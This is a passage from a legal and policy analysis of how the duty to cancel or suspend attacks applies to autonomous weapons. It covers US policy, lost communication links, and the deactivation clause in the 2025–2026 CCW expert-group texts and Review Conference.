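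To judge whether an attack would be disproportionate, the software would have to estimate how many civilians are nearby, including those indoors, and weigh the expected harm to them against the target's military value, which depends on the wider battle. Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems lack the judgement to do this.

He describes an easier method: programming the weapon to disengage at any sign of civilian harm, which removes the need to weigh that harm against military advantage. This makes the weapon less useful militarily, since an enemy could protect a tank by parking it near people, and a strike almost anywhere in a town will damage some civilian object. Over thinly populated country, this seems the most promising form of cancellation by machine. It still protects only the civilians whom the sensors can detect, which may not include a family asleep in a farmhouse.

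### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense sets its own rules on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive is internal policy and is not presented as an interpretation of Article 57. It dates from 2012, and Sari, writing in 2026, cites the January 2023 version.

In that version, weapons must complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Horowitz and Scharre found related safeguards in the 2012 text, including clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

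This is cancellation on internal evidence, much as Jensen describes it, except that the evidence is the time and the weapon's location. The rule would stop a munition from leaving its assigned area or searching past its deadline, but not from hitting a bus that entered that area before the deadline. The directive also does not require that an operator be able to recall every autonomous weapon in flight.

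The directive has a specific rule for lost communications with semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected. If the link degrades or fails, they must not select new targets themselves, but they may finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected.

Much of the protection is supposed to come from testing before launch. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, explains that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are evaluated, and that senior officials must also review some autonomous ones before formal development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the senior review. Testing and review can establish whether an abort function works, but not whether civilians will be near the target during a particular attack.

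### Links that fail

The third objection, a practical one, is that an enemy can jam a link with noise, or imitate its signal and take control. The ICRC itself lists hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures among the reasons these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. A radio link can also reveal the transmitter's position, which the enemy can then shell.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam drones heavily, and some attack drones now carry software that keeps them on a target after the link drops in the last part of the flight. This is good evidence that links fail and that armies will not abandon every strike when they do. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because an operator normally picks the target first, and the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on to a chosen target. Some drones there trail a fibre-optic cable instead,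 which radio jamming cannot affect, so armies sometimes have an alternative to a vulnerable radio link.

What a weapon does when it loses contact is a setting that somebody chooses in advance.

| Default on losing the link | Effect on the duty to cancel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nobody outside can stop the strike | Any change after the loss goes unnoticed unless the weapon detects it |
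| Hold fire and circle | Suspends the attack until contact returns | Fuel or battery runs down, so a further default must follow |
| Return | Ends the attack | May lead the enemy to the launch site; many munitions cannot land |
| Self-deactivate | Ends the attack | The munition falls somewhere, and the enemy can defeat it by jamming |

None of these is safe everywhere. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, whom Jensen quotes, infer from the duty of constant care that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when its link fails. A munition that deactivates itself above a housing estate may fall on the homes below.

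Whether a weapon continues or holds fire after losing contact can matter more than the quality of the link. In an example with invented figures, civilians come close to the target in 100 of 1,000 planned strikes. The link fails in 40 per cent of cases, whether or not civilians are present. When it works, the operator notices the civilians and aborts in time in eight cases out of ten. If the weapons continue after losing contact, 52 strikes go ahead with civilians present, 12 because the operator failed to stop them and 40 because no one could intervene. If the weapons hold fire instead, only the 12 remain, but 360 strikes that would have endangered no civilians are also held back.

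Whether an attacker has to maintain a link to a weapon after launch depends on what is feasible. Sari lists danger to their own troops and competing demands on scarce equipment among the military considerations that armed forces may legitimately take into account when verifying a target. The same reasoning should apply to links, so a commander need not order a crew to keep transmitting if doing so will probably get them killed.

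A commander who expects to lose the link to the weapon cannot count on it. If jamming usually begins ten kilometres short of the target, the commander has to judge the attack before activation on the basis that the weapon will be unsupervised over that distance. Against a warship in open water with no civilian vessels nearby, letting the weapon continue may be reasonable. Over a village, the commander should set it to hold fire if the link is lost, provided that it can then come down safely, or should use a weapon that stays under control. If neither is feasible and the expected civilian harm would be excessive, launching the attack is unlawful.

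## What states have written in the CCW expert group

The GGE's papers mostly refer to stopping an autonomous weapon as deactivation and list it among other measures for keeping humans in control. The rolling text of December 2025 includes deactivation in such a list but does not mention cancelling or suspending an attack.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW states took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 before setting up the GGE. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that IHL applies in full and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but none of them deals with stopping an attack. The closest is principle (c), under which interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law and may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life.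 A state could invoke this principle for thorough software testing and crew training as easily as for keeping an operator at an abort button.

### Proposals of 2021 and 2022

*Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compares ten proposals. All ten accept, explicitly or implicitly, that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons, and seven explicitly mention precautions in attack. The ten differ much more on what an operator must be able to do after activation, as six of them show.

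| Proposal | Reference to precautions | Measures that bear on stopping the weapon | Legal force sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile and Mexico, 2021 | Precautions in attack, in general | Constant supervision, ability to interrupt and deactivate, working self-deactivation features | Binding treaty |
| Seven European states, 2022 | Precautions in attack, in general | Ability to deactivate when necessary, "unless technically not feasible" | Commitments whose legal form stays open |
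| Argentina and seven others (draft "Protocol VI"), 2022 | IHL as a whole | "Remote or controlled deactivation" | Binding CCW protocol |
| United States and five partners, 2022 | Feasible precautions | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale, among others | None |
| China, 2022 | Precautions in general | Humans can suspend the weapon at any time | Treaty ban on the worst weapons, national measures for the rest |
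| Russia, 2022 | Articles 57 and 58 by number | Legal training and advice for commanders, among others | Existing law only |

Russia's paper refers to Article 57 as a whole, which includes the duty to cancel. But Russia wanted no new rules. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A state can therefore accept the duty in full and still reject any international requirement for the equipment needed to carry it out.

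Chile and Mexico came closest to turning the duty into a requirement for such equipment. Under their proposal, operators would constantly supervise the weapon so that they could interrupt and deactivate it during operation. They would also check that its self-deactivation features work as intended, especially when the user's legal assessment requires it. The legal assessment thus continues after activation, and self-deactivation supplements human intervention. For a distant weapon, constant supervision would in practice require a communication link.

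The Protocol VI draft, from a group of Latin American, African and Asian states, would also require its parties to keep a means of deactivation. But the stated purpose is to reduce or limit "unplanned damage". This is narrower than the duty to cancel, because a commander who learns that the building under attack has been a clinic all along must stop the attack even though the damage was planned.

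The European proposal takes a "two-tier approach", banning weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulating the others. It builds on a joint outline by France and Germany from September 2021. According to Anand and Puscas's summary, the outline lists communication links among the measures that states might take during an operation. Under the later paper, which France and Germany wrote with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, a human must approve any substantial change to the weapon's communication links. This assumes that the weapon has a link but does not require one.

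Both European texts excuse a state from providing a means of deactivation where this is "technically not feasible". A munition built without a receiver can't receive a command to stop. If the exception applies to the munition as built, it excuses any manufacturer who leaves the receiver out. The exception is much narrower if it applies only where the manufacturer could not have included one, which seems the more sensible reading. Article 57 raises the same question about when to judge feasibility.

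China's paper contains the most demanding test and, for many weapons, no consequence for failing it. An "acceptable" weapon is one that humans can suspend at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the duty to cancel, since no operator can suspend a munition half a second before impact or while an enemy is jamming the link. The treaty ban would cover "unacceptable" weapons, which China describes by five features:

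- a sufficiently lethal payload;
- no human intervention during the whole task;
- no way to terminate the operation once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing;
- the ability to learn and expand its own functions beyond human expectations.

China's paper calls for a ban on weapons with all five of the following characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control, cannot be terminated once started, have indiscriminate effects and learn autonomously. A loitering munition without a communications link may have the first three, but if it attacks only radars and does not learn, it falls outside the proposed ban. It is not "acceptable" under the paper either, because nobody can suspend its attack. The paper therefore has no clear category for such weapons, although the duty to cancel or suspend an attack is hardest to meet with them.

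The United States and its partners (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) proposed non-binding principles and good practices. Under these, people would apply their judgement in good faith to the information available at the time, and commanders could limit the weapon's targets, duration, area and scale. This fits the American view that human control is a means and not an end.

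### The precedent of the mine rules

The CCW already has binding rules on self-deactivation in its Amended Protocol II of 1996, which regulates landmines. Nobody can redirect or recall a landmine once it is laid. The Protocol prohibits remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, such as those scattered by aircraft or artillery, unless they have both a self-destruction mechanism and a backup self-deactivation feature. Under the Protocol's definition, a mine self-deactivates when a component it needs, such as a battery, is exhausted.

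Under the technical annex, no more than one activated mine in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. The rule is softer for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need mechanisms to destroy or disable themselves only "to the extent feasible".

Under the Protocol, anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must either have the self-destruction and self-deactivation features or be in a marked and fenced area that the soldiers keep under watch. A similar choice between a human and a mechanism later appeared in the rolling text. However, the soldiers watching the mines are there to keep civilians away and cannot cancel an explosion.

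The precedent shows that CCW states can agree on a precise engineering standard and make it law. It is a weaker model for the duty to cancel, because the mechanisms address the different danger of weapons that remain active after they stop serving a military purpose. The ICRC's 2025 proposal for weapons that nobody can stop closely follows the Protocol's formula for anti-vehicle mines.

### The deactivation clause in the rolling text

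The chair of the GGE, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 as a synthesis of states' proposals. Paragraph III.7.D of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, provides that states "should" ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" "and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

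"Should" makes the clause a recommendation, so a weapon with none of these features would not be unlawful for that reason alone. The same text uses stronger language elsewhere. It describes certain uses as "prohibited", and paragraph III.5 says armed forces "may only" use autonomous weapons in accordance with IHL, including precautions in attack. The duty to cancel is one of those precautions, so paragraph III.5 preserves it even though the deactivation clause is only a recommendation. Paragraph III.8 adds that states "must" take the listed measures into account in design, development and use. Designers would therefore have to consider a means of deactivation, but could decide against including one.

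"And/or" weakens the clause further, because a weapon can satisfy it with either a time limit or a means of recall. If someone activates a munition with no receiver and a two-hour battery at noon, and a bus pulls up beside the target at 12:40 just before the munition strikes, nobody could have cancelled the attack. The munition still satisfies the clause because its battery would have run out at two o'clock. A weapon that its operator can recall but that has no timer also satisfies the clause, even though it will keep searching for targets if an enemy jams the link. "And" alone would rule out both weapons, but it would require more equipment.

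The clause does not specify who deactivates the weapon or what counts as "timely". If "timely" means before an unlawful strike, the first option comes close to the duty to cancel. If it means before the weapon becomes a hazard to people returning to the area, the clause is closer to the mine rules. The list of measures is not exhaustive, so a communication link could also qualify, but the text does not mention one. The clause also does not require the operator to receive any information from the weapon.

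Deactivation also goes further than Article 57 requires, since the duty allows an attacker to suspend an attack and resume it when the civilians have left. An operator whose only option is to destroy an expensive munition may well hesitate, particularly if another look could resolve the doubt.

The July 2024 draft was firmer in two respects. As reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, it provided that states "must" limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. One way to do so was to ensure that "a human operator" could deactivate the weapon after activation. By December 2025, "must" had become "should" and the text no longer mentioned a human operator. But deactivation had become a separate item under human judgement and control, with the words "in a timely manner" added.

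The phrase "and/or" was in the text from July 2024, so it was not a late addition to weaken an agreed rule. States never agreed to the firmer verb either, because the July text was only the chair's proposal for discussion. The NGO Article 36 welcomed the reference to deactivation but cautioned against treating such mechanisms as a solution in themselves. It preferred to see them as one of several measures that help limit a weapon's effects, and the example of the two-hour munition supports that view.

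The July draft also prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate control or human judgement. The December text replaces this prohibition with a statement that such judgement and control are "needed". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the new wording does not make clear that a lack of control should lead to a ban. Under the July draft, a state could have argued that a weapon nobody can deactivate lacks appropriate control and is therefore illegal.

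### The last drafts of 2026

After the December text, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report in July and a revised draft on 3 September. The GGE adopted the final report by consensus at its closing session, which ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The chair had set aside the main paragraphs on human control for informal talks, and in open session on 2 September Russia and the United States objected to other paragraphs. Russia complained that nobody had defined terms such as "predictability" and "traceability", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States opposed a separate prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, arguing that existing prohibitions already cover them.

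The chair reported that day that delegations disagreed on whether the paragraph protecting civilians needed additional precautions in case people or objects change status. This question is close to the duty to cancel, but his explanation dealt with civilians who lose their protection, for instance by taking part in the fighting. Article 57(2)(b) deals mainly with the opposite case, where the target turns out to be protected or no longer military.

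Pakistan's delegate said that, under the draft paragraph on human control, people would be asked to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use will comply with IHL. A commander could complete this assessment before activating the weapon. The duty to cancel concerns circumstances that nobody anticipated, so even the best forecast seems unable to replace it.

The next day the chair dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and transfer because he could not find an acceptable verb. He told the United Nations meeting that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The deactivation clause of December 2025 raises the same problem. "Should" is accurate if deactivation is merely good practice, but it understates the law for some weapons if the rules on precautions already require a means of stopping them, as the ICRC's argument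 on choice of means implies.

Before the report's adoption, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the United Nations meeting of 4 September that the elements created no new obligations and that even the word "must" reflected only each state's existing obligations. Türkiye also said that references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This interpretation does not change Türkiye's duty to cancel under customary law, but it would make the report a poor basis for insisting on continuous supervision.

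The final characterisation of autonomous weapons may also exclude some of them. The chair distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon itself selects, and a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon sent against a specific group apparently falls outside the characterisation, and so outside the GGE's measures on control, even if it selects the individual vehicles itself. The duty to cancel would still apply, because Article 57 covers attacks with any weapon.

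Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists material deleted from the final report after certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes, including references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Deactivation is not on the list, which is some evidence that no state had it removed, though the clause may still have changed considerably. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The chair called the outcome "a monumental result" because 128 states with very different armies had agreed on a common set of elements.

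### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to go straight to negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the seven called for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028.

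Most parties favoured negotiations. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count. But a majority cannot adopt anything in the CCW, and the text became weaker during the last night. According to Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, supporters first gave up the term "framework protocol" and then "protocol". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

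The result was a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date and reports that states did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Under the old mandate, as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled, the GGE was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. States now have to produce the instrument itself. They have not yet decided whether it will be binding, and the same consensus rule will apply to that decision.

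As a result, states have yet to decide whether a means of deactivation becomes an obligation or remains a recommendation, and whether a timer is enough. A binding protocol that kept the December wording but changed "should" to "shall" would still permit the two-hour munition. To require that a human be able to stop the weapon, states would also have to remove the "or", and any one of the 128 parties could block that change.
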